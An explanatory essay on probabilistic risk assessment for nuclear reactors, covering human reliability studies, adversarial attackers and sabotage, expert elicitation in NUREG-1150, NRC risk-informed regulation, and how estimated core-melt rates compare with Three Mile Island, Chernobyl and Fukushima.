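The NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) compared predictions from human reliability analysis (HRA) with real operators' performance. Thirteen teams of analysts used a variety of methods to predict how 14 licensed crews would handle accidents in a full-scale control-room simulator at Halden, Norway. The crews did not know the scenarios in advance, and the people assessing the predictions did not see the crews' results until they had finished.

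The crews faced two kinds of accident, each in an easy and a hard version. In one kind, a tube ruptured in a steam generator, and the crew had to work out which generator was leaking and isolate it. All 14 crews did this in the easy version. In the hard version, the radiation instruments that would normally reveal the leak had failed, and 7 of the 14 crews did not complete the task.

In the other accident, the plant lost the water supply to its steam generators. In the hard version, two of the three water-level readings were false, which hid the signal to start an emergency form of cooling. The crews had enough time to act, but some were so absorbed in the procedure for restoring the water supply that they did not work out the real levels. The crews' actions varied widely, although analysts often assume that emergency procedures will lead all crews to act in much the same way.

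The predictions also varied widely, even though all the analysts had the same detailed descriptions of the tasks. Some teams gave the hardest tasks too low a probability of failure, sometimes after correctly identifying what would make them hard. Some gave very easy and very hard tasks probabilities that differed by less than a factor of ten. No method gave consistently high or low estimates, although regulators often assume that a particular method is cautious enough to use for screening.

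The dependence formulas based on THERP that most teams used for the second accident were too pessimistic. Every crew that failed to start the emergency cooling before the steam generators boiled dry started it later, in time to prevent core damage. The researchers concluded that analysts need to consider how new information and changing conditions can help a crew recover, as well as how one failure can lead to another.

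Seven failures among 14 crews are enough to discredit an estimated failure probability of one in 100. But 14 crews are too few to test small probabilities. Even if none of them failed, the true failure rate could be as high as 19 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The study also did not test whether different analysts using the same method would get the same answer, so some apparent differences between methods may be differences between analysts.

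### Sabotage

Operators make mistakes while trying to protect the reactor, whereas a saboteur is trying to damage it. Rasmussen's team left sabotage out of the calculation because nobody could estimate its probability with any confidence, and Lewis and colleagues agreed with that decision. The study's estimate for core melts therefore covers only accidents.

The team still argued that reactors were well protected. It said that thick-walled pipes, heavy shielding and emergency cooling would hinder a saboteur as well as protect against accidents, and that the worst sabotage should do no more harm than the worst accident. The second claim limits the harm from an attack but not how often attacks happen. The study's worst accident was so improbable because it required many failures at once, and a saboteur may be able to cause some of those failures together.

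Lewis and colleagues pointed out that a saboteur could force a shutdown and expensive repairs much more easily than melt the core, but they still considered sabotage an important issue. They also thought that plants might need different designs and sites in parts of the world where conventional war was possible, because damage to a reactor could add substantially to the public's risk.

### An attacker who looks for the weak point

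A fixed probability for each branch can mislead when the tree includes a person or AI system that can observe the safeguards and respond to them. An attacker may wait until a backup pump is out of service, whereas the main pump is no more likely to fail at random during that time.

Suppose terrorists may attack one of two buildings, A or B, and an analyst puts the chance that they will choose A at 80 percent. The owner can spend the whole security budget on A or split it between the two. The table shows the chance that an attack succeeds, first with the analyst's fixed probabilities and then with terrorists who see the defences and pick the weaker building.

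| Security | Success at A | Success at B | Fixed probabilities | Attacker picks the weaker building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| All on A | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Split | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

With fixed probabilities, the owner should spend everything on protecting A. If the attacker can see the defences, splitting the money is better. The analyst's original estimate of 80 percent may have been good while A was the easier target, but protecting A makes it wrong.

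### The bioterrorism event tree

In 2006, the US Department of Homeland Security completed an assessment of the risk from 28 biological agents, in which it assigned probabilities to attackers' choices. It cited probabilistic risk assessments of nuclear reactors as the basis for its method. A National Research Council committee examined the model in *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk* (2008).

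The event tree's 17 stages ran from how often terrorists attempt an attack to whether the authorities detect it. The attackers determined the outcome at 12 stages, and the authorities had a chance to detect or stop them at the other five. The model treated every outcome, including the attackers' decisions, as random, with probabilities supplied by experts. It then combined the probability of each path with an estimate of the resulting deaths, and ranked the agents by their share of the total risk.

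The committee objected that the model took the attackers' choices as an input instead of calculating them. If scientists discovered that an agent was far more or less deadly than they had thought, the model's estimate of deaths would change, but its probability of terrorists choosing that agent would stay the same. To give sound probabilities in advance, the experts would have had to think through the terrorists' whole decision, and the committee saw no evidence that they had. It also thought that any detected attack would change the probabilities throughout the tree, so analysts would have to estimate them again.

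The committee recommended treating terrorists as intelligent adversaries who observe American defences and pursue their own goals. Analysts would estimate the risk cautiously by working out how well the defences held up against hypothetical attacks designed to get around them, rather than by predicting what terrorists would actually do.

Some of the model's problems had nothing to do with adversaries. One stage allowed terrorists who had succeeded once to attack again, until the authorities stopped them. If each further attack succeeds with probability λ, the expected number of successful attacks is

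**1 + λ + λ² + λ³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − λ)**

When λ is 0.9, this comes to 10. The department's original formula gave 1.25, and its replacement, adopted after the committee pointed out the mistake, gave 91. The department also scaled the agents' risks to add up to 1, so a new defence that cut the deaths from every agent to a third would not have changed any of the published results.

The Department of Homeland Security promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations in later versions. Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) defended PRA in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*. They agreed that terrorists may adapt to defences and suggested that game theory could help. But they argued that every probability, whether of an attacker's choice, a natural hazard or an engineering failure, depends on what the analyst currently knows. They considered the expected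 losses a useful first indication of the risk.

According to *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011), applying probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to terrorism is "unjustified in general", because attackers can seek information before they decide what to do. Even if the defender's experts are unbiased and well calibrated, they can misjudge an attack because the attacker knows something they don't. Suppose a site has ten gates, and the guards know that one lock is faulty but not which one. They are right to give each lock a 10 percent chance of being faulty. An intruder who chooses a gate at random gets in 10 percent of the time, but one who has tested all the locks gets in every time.

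Ezell and colleagues are right that an attacker's choice can have a probability, and the formula for an accident sequence allows that probability to depend on the defences. But analysts then have to estimate it again for each set of defences considered, and the 2006 tree could contain more than 5,000 probabilities for a single agent. The estimates in that tree also did not depend on the defences, so the committee's objection to the department's model holds.

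### Putting the decisions back

The committee wanted analysts to put back the decisions that reactor engineers had left out when they adapted decision trees into event trees. An analyst solves a decision tree by working backward from the final outcomes, averaging over the branches at each random event and taking the branch that the person deciding would prefer at each decision. The last column of the table of buildings is calculated this way, so the probability that the attacker chooses A is an output of the calculation.

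If the attacker can't see the defences, each side has to consider what the other will do, and the analyst needs game theory. Suppose one guard can protect either of two buildings, A or B, an attack succeeds only if the building is unguarded, and both sides value A twice as much as B. If the guard always stood at A, the attacker would always go to B. The guard does best by choosing at random and standing at A two-thirds of the time. If A is worth 2 and B is worth 1, an attack on A then gains 2 × 1/3 on average and an attack on B gains 1 × 2/3, so the attacker does equally well with either. By the same reasoning, the attacker does best by choosing A only one-third of the time, which makes the more valuable building the less likely target because the guard is usually there.

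To use these models, an analyst has to guess what the attackers want, how much they know and how well they plan. It is cautious to assume the best-informed attacker, but doing so may lead a defender to spend heavily against attacks that no real group could carry out. The models also don't estimate how often people will try to attack, and the committee recommended dropping that stage from the bioterrorism tree. A model that starts from an attempted attack can help an owner choose between defences, but it gives no frequency of sabotage to add to a reactor's estimated rate of core damage.

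## How are such risk assessments made and used in nuclear regulation now?

Reactor PRAs still leave out sabotage, but they have changed a lot since the Commission restricted their use in January 1979. Two months later came the accident at Three Mile Island, and both major investigations of it recommended that the NRC staff use PRA more, alongside their traditional methods. European regulators had been more receptive to PRA. According to Taylor's *Final Reports of the NUREG-1150 Review Committees* (1990), German engineers had repeated the 1975 study for their own reactors and got comparable results. Both Germany and Sweden changed plant designs because of such studies.

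American plant owners began to commission studies of individual plants. Commonwealth Edison finished one of Zion, near Chicago, in 1981, and the owners of Indian Point, near New York City, soon followed. These studies treated fires and earthquakes as significant risks, though Rasmussen's team had judged them minor. In 1988 the NRC asked the owner of every licensed plant to look for weak points specific to that plant, and nearly all planned to use a PRA.

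The NRC also replaced the Reactor Safety Study with *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), usually known as NUREG-1150. It covers five plants: Surry and Peach Bottom, which the earlier study also covered, plus Zion, Sequoyah in Tennessee and Grand Gulf in Mississippi. The NRC called it a snapshot of the plants as they stood in March 1988 and warned readers not to treat it as an estimate for any others.

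### Three levels

Engineers divide a PRA into three levels, according to how far they follow the accident.

- **Level 1** ends with core damage. The result is a rate per reactor-year, like the figures for Surry and the invented plant.
- **Level 2** follows the radioactive material out of the fuel and through the containment. The result is how much escapes, in what form, when and how often.
- **Level 3** follows the material through the air, soil and food outside the plant, and estimates deaths, illness and contaminated land.

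At the invented plant, grid failures damage the core 60 times per million reactor-years. Suppose the containment fails early in one in ten of these accidents. The Level 2 result is then 6 large releases per million reactor-years. If each release kills 20 people on average, the Level 3 result is 120 deaths per million reactor-years, or 0.00012 per reactor-year.

The later levels need more assumptions. For Level 2, the NRC's contractors could run the detailed computer models only 10 or 20 times per plant, so they calculated thousands of other releases with much simpler equations fitted to those runs. For Level 3, they tried about 160 kinds of weather and assumed that 99.5 percent of people within ten miles would evacuate. They had no time to estimate how uncertain the rest of the Level 3 calculation was. Many PRAs therefore stop at Level 1, with a shortened Level 2 that estimates only the rate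 of large early releases, the kind most likely to kill people before they can leave.

### Asking the experts

The 1987 draft of NUREG-1150 drew 55 letters, totalling about 800 pages. In a later volume, the NRC grouped most of the criticism into four categories: poor methods for obtaining expert judgment, outdated information, calculations that readers could not follow, and badly presented results. Lewis and colleagues had made similar complaints in 1978. The NRC had the work redone, this time with a formal procedure for obtaining probabilities from specialists where data are lacking, known as expert elicitation.

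The analysts first chose questions about quantities that were very uncertain, mattered to the risk and lacked widely accepted data, such as how the seals on a coolant pump behave when they lose their cooling. The experts could then add or drop questions.

Seven panels of 3 to 10 experts answered the questions. Their members came from the nuclear industry, universities, and the NRC and its contractors. Specialists in decision analysis trained them to express what they knew as probability distributions, and warned them that people tend to be too confident. The experts practised on questions whose answers were in an almanac, so they could check their own answers.

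Each panel then heard presentations on its questions from researchers, plant staff and other interested people, often for several days. The experts also received written material that suggested ways to break each question into parts. They had one to four months to search for data, run calculations and work out an answer.

When a panel met again, its members explained their methods to one another but did not discuss their probabilities, because people in a group tend to shift their answers towards everyone else's. Each expert gave their probabilities in a private interview with two members of the project, one trained in elicitation and one who knew the technical subject. The interviewers recorded the expert's reasoning as well as the numbers, and each expert later checked the write-up.

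Finally, the analysts averaged the distributions, giving every expert equal weight. For n experts, the combined probability of any outcome x is

**P(x) = [P₁(x) + P₂(x) + … + Pₙ(x)] ÷ n**

The NRC chose equal weights because this simple method had performed best in many studies. The analysts carried the results through the trees using Latin hypercube sampling, a version of Monte Carlo simulation. It splits each distribution into bands of equal probability and draws one value from each band, so even a modest number of runs includes the extremes.

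### One expert in five

Equal weighting lets a single dissenter move the mean a long way. Suppose four experts estimate one accident per million reactor-years and a fifth estimates 100. The median estimate is 1 per million reactor-years, but the mean is 20.8.

Something similar happened with earthquakes, which NUREG-1150 covered only for Surry and Peach Bottom. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had asked five seismologists to weight eight models of how ground shaking weakens with distance. Four gave one model no weight. The fifth, who had devised it, gave it 100 percent, so its average weight was 20 percent. The reviewers identified this as the main reason Livermore's estimates of earthquake hazard were consistently higher than those of EPRI, whose consultants had agreed on weights according to how well each model fitted the data.

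The NRC considered both Livermore's and EPRI's methods of estimating earthquake hazard sound and published results for each. At Surry, the mean rate of core damage from earthquakes was 116 per million reactor-years with Livermore's estimates and 25 with EPRI's. At Peach Bottom, the corresponding rates were 77 and 3.

Livermore's average is the right expected value if the fifth expert, the dissenter, had a one in five chance of being right. Nobody had judged his chances to be one in five; that figure followed from inviting five people. But leaving him out would have meant treating him as certainly wrong, and taking a geometric mean would have hidden the choice, as it did with the control rods in 1975.

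The reviewers were a committee chaired by Herbert Kouts, a nuclear safety official, and included Rasmussen himself. They thought formal elicitation was better than the usual practice, in which analysts make informal judgments and often don't record the reasons, but less defensible than experiments or well-tested calculations. They had several other criticisms:

- The panels had too many analysts and too few engineers with practical experience of the equipment.
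- Some experts had to produce several thousand numbers each.
- The analysts asked for opinions on things they could have calculated or measured, including the leaking pump seals.
- On whether a hot coolant pipe would burst before the reactor vessel did, only one of three experts gave a probability distribution. The other two gave verbal answers, and the reviewers could not see how anyone had averaged the three.

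The committee still recommended publishing the report without major reanalysis. It thought the cost made another elicitation on this scale unlikely for several years.

### Surry and Peach Bottom, 15 years on

NUREG-1150 estimates a mean of about 41 cases of core damage per million reactor-years at Surry from accidents that start with equipment failures, operator errors or the loss of grid power. The table shows this alongside the 1975 estimates.

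| What leads to core damage at Surry | 1975, per million reactor-years | 1990, per million reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| Pipe breaks and other leaks | 29 | 6 |
| Loss of electric power | 6 | 28 |
| Other disturbances, including failed shutdowns | 3 | 3 |
| Leaks that bypass the containment | 4 | 3 |
| All of these accidents | about 60 | 41 |

(The 1975 rows add up to less than 60 for the reasons given with the earlier table.)

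The 1975 figures are medians and the 1990 figures are means, which makes the fall look smaller than it was. With an error factor of 5, a median of 60 per million corresponds to a mean of about 97. At Peach Bottom, where the 1975 median was 29 per million, the 1990 mean and median were both below 10. According to the NRC's *Perspectives and Uses*, the part of the report that compares the two studies, the ranges for both plants overlap considerably with those of 1975. For the five plants in NUREG-1150, the top of the 90 percent range is between 10 and 100 times the bottom.

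Some of the improvement was real. Surry's owner had connected the emergency cooling systems of its two reactors, so that either could back up the other. This cut the risk from small leaks, even though analysts had learned about the pump seals and now expected such leaks to start ten times as often. Peach Bottom's two reactors could share four diesel generators, and better maintenance had cut the generators' failure rate by a factor of ten.

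Some of the improvement came from changes in the analysis. The only way Rasmussen's team had counted for operators to recover from a failure was restoring electric power. The new analysts counted other ways too, and they gave the Peach Bottom crew some chance of cooling the core even after the containment had failed.

Fires added an estimated mean of 11 accidents per million reactor-years at Surry and 19 at Peach Bottom, where they outweighed all internal accidents combined. Including earthquakes brings Surry's total mean to about 77 using EPRI's estimates of the earthquake hazard and 168 using Livermore's. Surry had become safer against the accidents that Rasmussen's team had calculated, but its estimated total risk may have been no lower, because analysts had started to count hazards that his team had dismissed.

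The NRC advised caution about any core damage rate below 10 per million reactor-years, because accidents outside the model could easily add more than that. NUREG-1150 leaves out sabotage, accidents that start while a reactor is shut down or at low power, and mistakes in which operators do something harmful that nobody planned for.

### What one generator is worth

A list of accidents and their rates doesn't show an owner which equipment deserves attention. For that, analysts use importance measures, which show how the total would change if one component were perfect or useless:

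**risk reduction worth = current rate ÷ rate if the component never fails**

**risk achievement worth = rate if the component always fails ÷ current rate**

In the invented plant, backup power fails if both generators fail (0.05 × 0.05) or the switchgear fails (0.0005), and core damage occurs 60 times per million reactor-years. If one generator never failed, only the switchgear could cut off backup power, and the rate would be

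0.1 × 0.0005 × 0.2 = 0.00001,

or 10 per million. If that generator always failed, the plant would depend on the other one:

0.1 × (0.05 + 0.0005) × 0.2 = 0.00101,

or 1,010 per million.

| Component | Rate if it never fails | Rate if it always fails | Risk reduction worth | Risk achievement worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One generator | 10 | 1,010 | 6 | 17 |
| Switchgear | 50 | 20,000 | 1.2 | 333 |

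An owner with money for one improvement should spend it on a generator, because better switchgear would barely lower the rate. The owner should still take the most care to keep the switchgear in its present condition, since it contributes little to the risk only because it is so reliable.

Both measures depend on what else is in the model. If the analyst adds the flood that damages the core 500 times per million reactor-years, a generator that never failed would lower the total only from 560 to 510, and the generator's risk reduction worth would drop from 6 to 1.1.

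The figure of 1,010 is right when a generator is out of service for planned maintenance, because the maintenance is no evidence that the other one has failed. But when a generator has just failed for an unknown reason, the same cause may have disabled the other. If a tenth of generator failures have a cause that disables both, the chance that the second has failed too is 0.007025 ÷ 0.05, or 14 percent, and the rate is about 2,800 per million until someone finds the cause.

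### Risk-informed, not risk-based

Suppose the owner of the invented plant wants to service a generator while the reactor is running, which would take it out of use for ten more days a year. During those days the rate of core damage is 1,010 per million reactor-years instead of 60, so the yearly average rises by

950 × 10/365 = 26 per million.

The NRC issued guidance for such requests in 1998 as Regulatory Guide 1.174, and the current edition is *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018). The owner estimates how much a change would raise the rates of core damage and of large early releases. NRC staff compare the increases with limits that are stricter for plants where the existing rate is high. Leaving a flood out of the assessment would therefore matter here, because the owner would claim a total of 60 when the true total was 560.

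The Commission had already set a goal in 1986 that a nearby person's risk of dying soon after a reactor accident should be no more than a thousandth of their risk from all other accidents. The Reactor Safety Study put the annual risk of dying in a motor accident alone at one in 4,000, so the limit for a reactor is at least one in 4 million a year.

The NRC calls its approach "risk-informed", which, as Bartel explains, means that it combines calculated probabilities with engineering judgment. In a "risk-based" approach, the probabilities alone would determine the decision. In its 1995 policy statement, the NRC kept PRA as a supplement to the fixed requirements, but also called for more use of it in all regulatory matters, as far as the methods and data could support it.

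The difference shows when a calculation makes a safeguard look unnecessary. If a plant's PRA gives one case of core damage per million reactor-years, its owner could argue that such a rare accident doesn't justify the cost of a strong containment. Under risk-based regulation, that argument might succeed. But if the analysts have missed something and the true rate is 100 per million, a containment that holds nine times out of ten would still prevent 90 of the 100 releases.

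Regulators have no similar calculation for deciding how many layers of defence are enough. The NRC revised Regulatory Guide 1.174 in 2018 mainly to expand its guidance on judging layered defences. The Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry, objected that the factors listed in a draft might be "overly prescriptive". According to the NRC's record of the comments, the institute pointed out that the Commission had decided in 2016 against formal criteria for whether such defences were adequate. NRC staff must therefore still use judgment where the risk calculation is least reliable.

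Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, compared nuclear power with aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines. They found that all five combine fixed guarantees against unacceptable events with probabilities for the wider range of risks.

### The rules in 2026

The NRC's *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities* (Regulatory Guide 1.200) endorses the industry standards and peer reviews that owners of water-cooled reactors use for their PRAs. The guide is not a law, and an owner may propose another way to show that a PRA is good enough for a decision.

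The standard that the NRC cites in Regulatory Guide 1.174 comes from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers and the American Nuclear Society. It covers core damage and large early releases, from causes inside and outside the plant, while the reactor is producing power. It therefore includes fires and earthquakes, which NUREG-1150 covered at only two of its five plants, but excludes accidents during a shutdown.

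Owners of plants with the newer combined licence, which covers both construction and operation, have stricter duties. According to NRC guidance, they must maintain and upgrade a PRA until the plant closes permanently. By the time they apply to renew the licence, the PRA must cover every type of initiating event and every mode of operation, including shutdown.

The newest guidance concerns reactors cooled by something other than ordinary water, such as gas, liquid metal or molten salt. The NRC issued a guide to PRAs for these designs in March 2022 for a two-year trial. On 20 August 2026 it published a revised edition, *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Non-Light Water Reactor Risk-Informed Activities* (2026), again for trial use, and invited comments. Analysts of these designs have far fewer records of component failures than analysts of water-cooled plants. In some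 designs the fuel is already liquid, so "core melt" cannot serve as the top event, and analysts must define a different one before drawing the tree.

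## How do the estimates compare with the accidents that have happened?

By the mid-2020s, the world's power reactors had run for a little over 20,000 reactor-years. In that time, three accidents destroyed cores at large power plants: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. We can count these accidents to roughly test the estimated rates, but tracing how each one unfolded is a better way to check whether analysts had drawn the right event and fault trees.

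### Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Backup pumps started, but a maintenance error blocked their water. The reactor heated up, and the rising pressure opened a relief valve, as designed. The reactor then shut down automatically. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and the reactor's cooling water began to escape.

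A second valve in the same line could have stopped the leak, but the control panel indicated that the relief valve was closed, so the operators had no obvious reason to close the second one. Emergency pumps automatically began replacing the lost water. The operators cut them back because an instrument showed the reactor's cooling system filling up. The reading was misleading, since steam forming in the system was pushing up the water level where the instrument measured it. The operators did not close the second valve until 138 minutes into the accident, and about half the core melted. The containment held, and little radioactivity reached the public.

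Bartel credits the Reactor Safety Study with identifying small leaks as a likely start to a core melt, and with estimating that a containment would usually hold back most of the radioactive material. But the study had no sequence in which operators misread an instrument and turned off the pumps they needed, as they did at Three Mile Island. It also described the Westinghouse reactor at Surry, not a Babcock & Wilcox reactor like the one at Three Mile Island.

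The study's estimates for individual failures agreed well with operating experience. It had put the chance of a relief valve sticking open at one in 100, with an error factor of 10. By 1980 the NRC knew of three such failures in about 150 openings, or one in 50. The study also estimated that a plant would lose its main water supply three times a year, which matched the record of Babcock & Wilcox plants in the year before the accident.

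The trees did much worse. Morris Udall, whose complaint had led to the Lewis review, asked the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards what probability the study's methods would have given to two earlier incidents at Babcock & Wilcox plants. Three of the committee's research fellows calculated this, and did the same for Three Mile Island. Tracing that accident on the study's tree for shutdowns gave 0.08 per reactor-year, or about one accident every 12 years at each plant, while the tree for small pipe breaks gave 0.0008. Neither result meant much, because any loss of the main water supply in a Babcock & Wilcox reactor opened the relief valve, and the study's trees, which were drawn for the Surry plant, left this out.

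The fellows then drew a new tree, using mostly the study's own data:

3 × 0.5 × 0.03 × 0.027 × 0.125 = 0.00015

The plant loses its main water supply three times a year. The relief valve is in use in only half of those cases, because owners had often blocked it off, and when in use it sticks open 3 percent of the time. The last two numbers in the calculation are the probabilities that the operators cut back the emergency pumps and that they fail to stop the leak in time. Nobody had drawn the event tree before the accident, though the fellows thought anyone could have done this calculation by then, because the data and the method already existed.

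The result depends heavily on the operators. The 0.027 is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, which treats three people in the control room as making the same mistake independently, and the 0.125 is 0.5 cubed for the same reason. But the three were reading the same instruments and following the same procedure, which called for cutting back the pumps when the level was high. If one person's mistake meant that all three made it, the calculation would be

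3 × 0.5 × 0.03 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.00675,

which is 44 times higher. Babcock & Wilcox reactors had run for something like 30 reactor-years by March 1979. The chance of such an accident in that time would have been about one in 220 on the fellows' figure and nearly one in five on the other.

Engineers at Électricité de France, the French state utility, found an even wider gap. They estimated the accident's probability at 3 in 10 million using the study's methods, but at up to 6 in 1,000 when they treated the events as connected by operator errors. The advisory committee warned that the probability of a past sequence of events is "ill-defined" because it depends on which similar sequences the analyst groups with it.

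People who disagreed about whether experts had predicted the Three Mile Island accident were often talking about different things. In *Supplemental View*, Pigford, a member of the presidential commission on the accident, wrote that analysts had predicted an accident of this type. According to an account published by the American Nuclear Society, the plant's safety analysis left out very small leaks, and nobody then understood how differently the plant would respond to a stuck relief valve. Both can be true, since Pigford meant the general type of accident and the other account concerns this plant. The commission, as quoted in Physics Today, blamed poor training, unclear procedures and a badly designed control room, and considered an accident like this one "eventually inevitable".

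### The rehearsal at Davis-Besse

One of the incidents Udall asked about was almost the same as the Three Mile Island accident and happened 18 months earlier. On 24 September 1977, the main water supply failed at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The relief valve's controls were missing a relay, so the valve opened and closed about nine times and then stuck open. The operators turned off the emergency pumps after about three minutes, as the crew at Three Mile Island later did. They worked out what was wrong after about 20 minutes and closed the second valve. The reactor was running at only 9 percent power with almost new fuel, so it was producing much less heat than the one at Three Mile Island.

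Davis-Besse was a precursor. Lewis's group had recommended in 1978 that the NRC analyse precursors as they happened, and in the summer of 1979 the NRC set up a programme to do so, according to the National Academies' *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). Analysts enter the failures from a real event into an event tree and calculate the conditional probability of core damage, which is the probability that the remaining safeguards would have failed too.

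At the invented plant with two generators, backup power fails 0.003 of the time and crews miss the deadline for restoring power 0.2 of the time. A grid failure therefore has a conditional probability of core damage of 0.003 × 0.2, or 0.0006. If one generator also fails to start, only the other generator and the switchgear stand between the plant and a blackout, and the probability rises to

(0.05 + 0.0005) × 0.2 = 0.0101.

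The second event deserves about 17 times as much attention, although in both cases the lights stayed on.

*Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (Minarick and Kukielka, 1982) contains the programme's first results, which cover 1969 to 1979. Lochbaum writes that the analysts narrowed 19,400 event reports to 529 for detailed review, then to 169 precursors, 52 of which they judged significant. From these they estimated between 1.7 and 4.5 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years, according to the NRC. That is 34 to 90 times the Reactor Safety Study's estimate. Three Mile Island, the Browns Ferry fire, and the 1978 loss of instruments at the Rancho Seco plant in California contributed most to the new estimate.

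The estimate was controversial. The nuclear industry did its own calculations for the 52 events and agreed with the NRC only about Three Mile Island, where the core had melted. The probability it calculated for the Browns Ferry fire was less than one-hundredth of the NRC's.

Adding up precursors can give too high a total. Analysts count a component that failed as certain to have failed, but they give a component that worked its usual chance of failing. This is sensible for ranking events, because the component that worked might have failed. But in a total, it gives too little credit for the components that worked. If an analyst at the invented plant scored every grid failure this way and added up the results, the total would average about 260 cases of core damage per million reactor-years, although the plant's true rate is 60.

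The typical gap between the industry's estimates and the NRC's has since shrunk from a factor of about 50 to a factor of about 8, although Lochbaum argues that the two have hardly come closer. The industry's probabilities averaged 11.8 percent of the NRC's for the ten most serious early events and 12.7 percent for ten serious safety violations since 2000. But the first average includes Three Mile Island at 100 percent, and the other nine events average only about 2 percent. A factor of 8 is still a large disagreement between people using similar trees for the same plants, and the industry's number was lower in every case except Three Mile Island.

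Later precursors were milder. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Precursors to potential severe core damage accidents*, which covered 1980 and 1981, found signs of a lower average rate, though not every decrease was statistically significant. The NRC (1998) reported that 1997 was the first year without an event that had more than a one in 10,000 chance of leading to core damage, after an average of five a year over the previous decade. Davis-Besse appeared on the list again in 2002, when workers found that acid from the cooling water had eaten through the steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The NRC put the probability of core damage at about 6 in 1,000. The worst event of the following two decades was a windstorm in 2020 that cut off grid power to the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa and had about an 8 in 10,000 chance of leading to core damage.

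### Chernobyl and Fukushima

Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, is a poor test of the American event trees and fault trees. Its reactor used graphite to sustain the chain reaction, and when its cooling water boiled, the power could rise instead of fall. It had no American-style containment building. On 26 April 1986, during a test for which the operators had switched off several safety systems, the power surged and explosions destroyed the reactor.

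Fukushima Daiichi, on Japan's Pacific coast, is a much better comparison, because its reactors were from the same family as Peach Bottom's. On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut the plant off from the grid. The three running reactors shut down, and backup generators started. Less than an hour later a tsunami flooded the site and disabled most of the generators and switchgear, along with the batteries at two of the reactors. Crews needed more than a week to restore power from the grid, and all three cores melted.

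This was the accident sequence of the invented plant, and the Reactor Safety Study had included it in 1975. Bartel notes that the NRC took until 1988 to issue a rule on it. In Japan, a 1990 regulatory guide said that designers did not need to consider a long loss of power, because crews could be expected to repair the lines or the generators. The chance of a quick repair depends on the cause. The guide's assumption might be reasonable for an ordinary grid failure, but a wave that floods the generators also wrecks the roads, cables and pumps that repair crews need.

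The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company, had also considered the possibility of a tsunami this large. It had assessed the plant for waves of about 6 metres, but in 2008 its own trial calculation, based on a government warning about large offshore earthquakes, gave a height of up to 15.7 metres. The company asked a committee of civil engineers to study the question but had built no new defences by 2011. The ground at the first four reactors was 10 metres above the sea, and the water reached about 15. The PRAs done for Japanese plants dealt mainly with failures inside the plant. An analyst who accepted 6 metres as the highest plausible wave would have screened out tsunamis at this site, and the estimated core damage rate would have been misleadingly low. The Onagawa plant was closer to the earthquake but stood on higher ground, and its reactors stayed safe.

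One wave also defeated the habit of analysing each reactor separately. At 50 core melts per million reactor-years, the chance that three particular reactors would all melt in the same year, if they were independent, is

0.00005 × 0.00005 × 0.00005,

or about one in 8 trillion. The reactors shared a coastline and a ground level, and twelve of the site's 13 generators stopped working. The survivor was cooled by air instead of seawater, and it kept two other reactors safe. Once the cores were melting, the reactors also endangered one another. Explosions at two of them damaged cables and hoses that workers had laid out to save the third. Vaishanav, in *Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation for External Hazard Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, warns that assumptions built into standard tree software can break down in events more severe than the plant's design allowed for, when shared failures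 also become more likely.

### Three accidents or five cores?

If accidents happen independently at a constant average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. Write λ for the expected number. The probability of exactly k accidents is

**P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k ÷ k!**

where k! means k × (k − 1) × … × 1. At the 1975 estimate of 0.00005 per reactor-year, 20,000 reactor-years give

λ = 0.00005 × 20,000 = 1.

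The chances of zero, one and two accidents are then 37, 37 and 18 percent, which leaves 8 percent for three or more. The chance of five or more is 0.4 percent. The three accidents melted five cores, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. So the estimate looks somewhat low if one counts accidents and badly wrong if one counts melted cores.

The answer also depends on which reactors are counted. The table uses round figures of 15,000 reactor-years for the two reactor types the study analysed and 5,000 for the United States.

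| What is counted | Reactor-years | Expected | Observed | Chance of at least that many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents, all designs | 20,000 | 1 | 3 | 8% |
| Melted cores, all designs | 20,000 | 1 | 5 | 0.4% |
| Accidents, the study's two types | 15,000 | 0.75 | 2 | 17% |
| Melted cores, the study's two types | 15,000 | 0.75 | 4 | 0.7% |
| Accidents, United States | 5,000 | 0.25 | 1 | 22% |

The Poisson formula doesn't apply to the rows that count melted cores, because it assumes independent events and a single tsunami caused three of the meltdowns. A test of the accident rate should therefore count accidents. The number of melted cores still matters for estimating the expected harm, since three can release more radioactive material than one.

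The number of accidents is debatable. Fuel also melted at several early reactors, including Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966, Lucens in Switzerland in 1969, and two gas-cooled reactors at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980. These accidents were smaller, and the reactor designs were very different. Adding all four would bring the total to seven. If the expected number were one, the chance of seven or more would be less than 0.01 percent.

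None of this refutes the Reactor Safety Study, given its uncertainty range. The top of that range, 250 core melts per million reactor-years, implies 5 melts in the 20,000 reactor-years worldwide. Robert Budnitz, who served on Lewis's group, said in 2015 that the study's frequencies were "more or less right", and the record supports him to within a factor of about three. The study's estimates were meant to cover only 100 American reactors for about five years, not the worldwide record.

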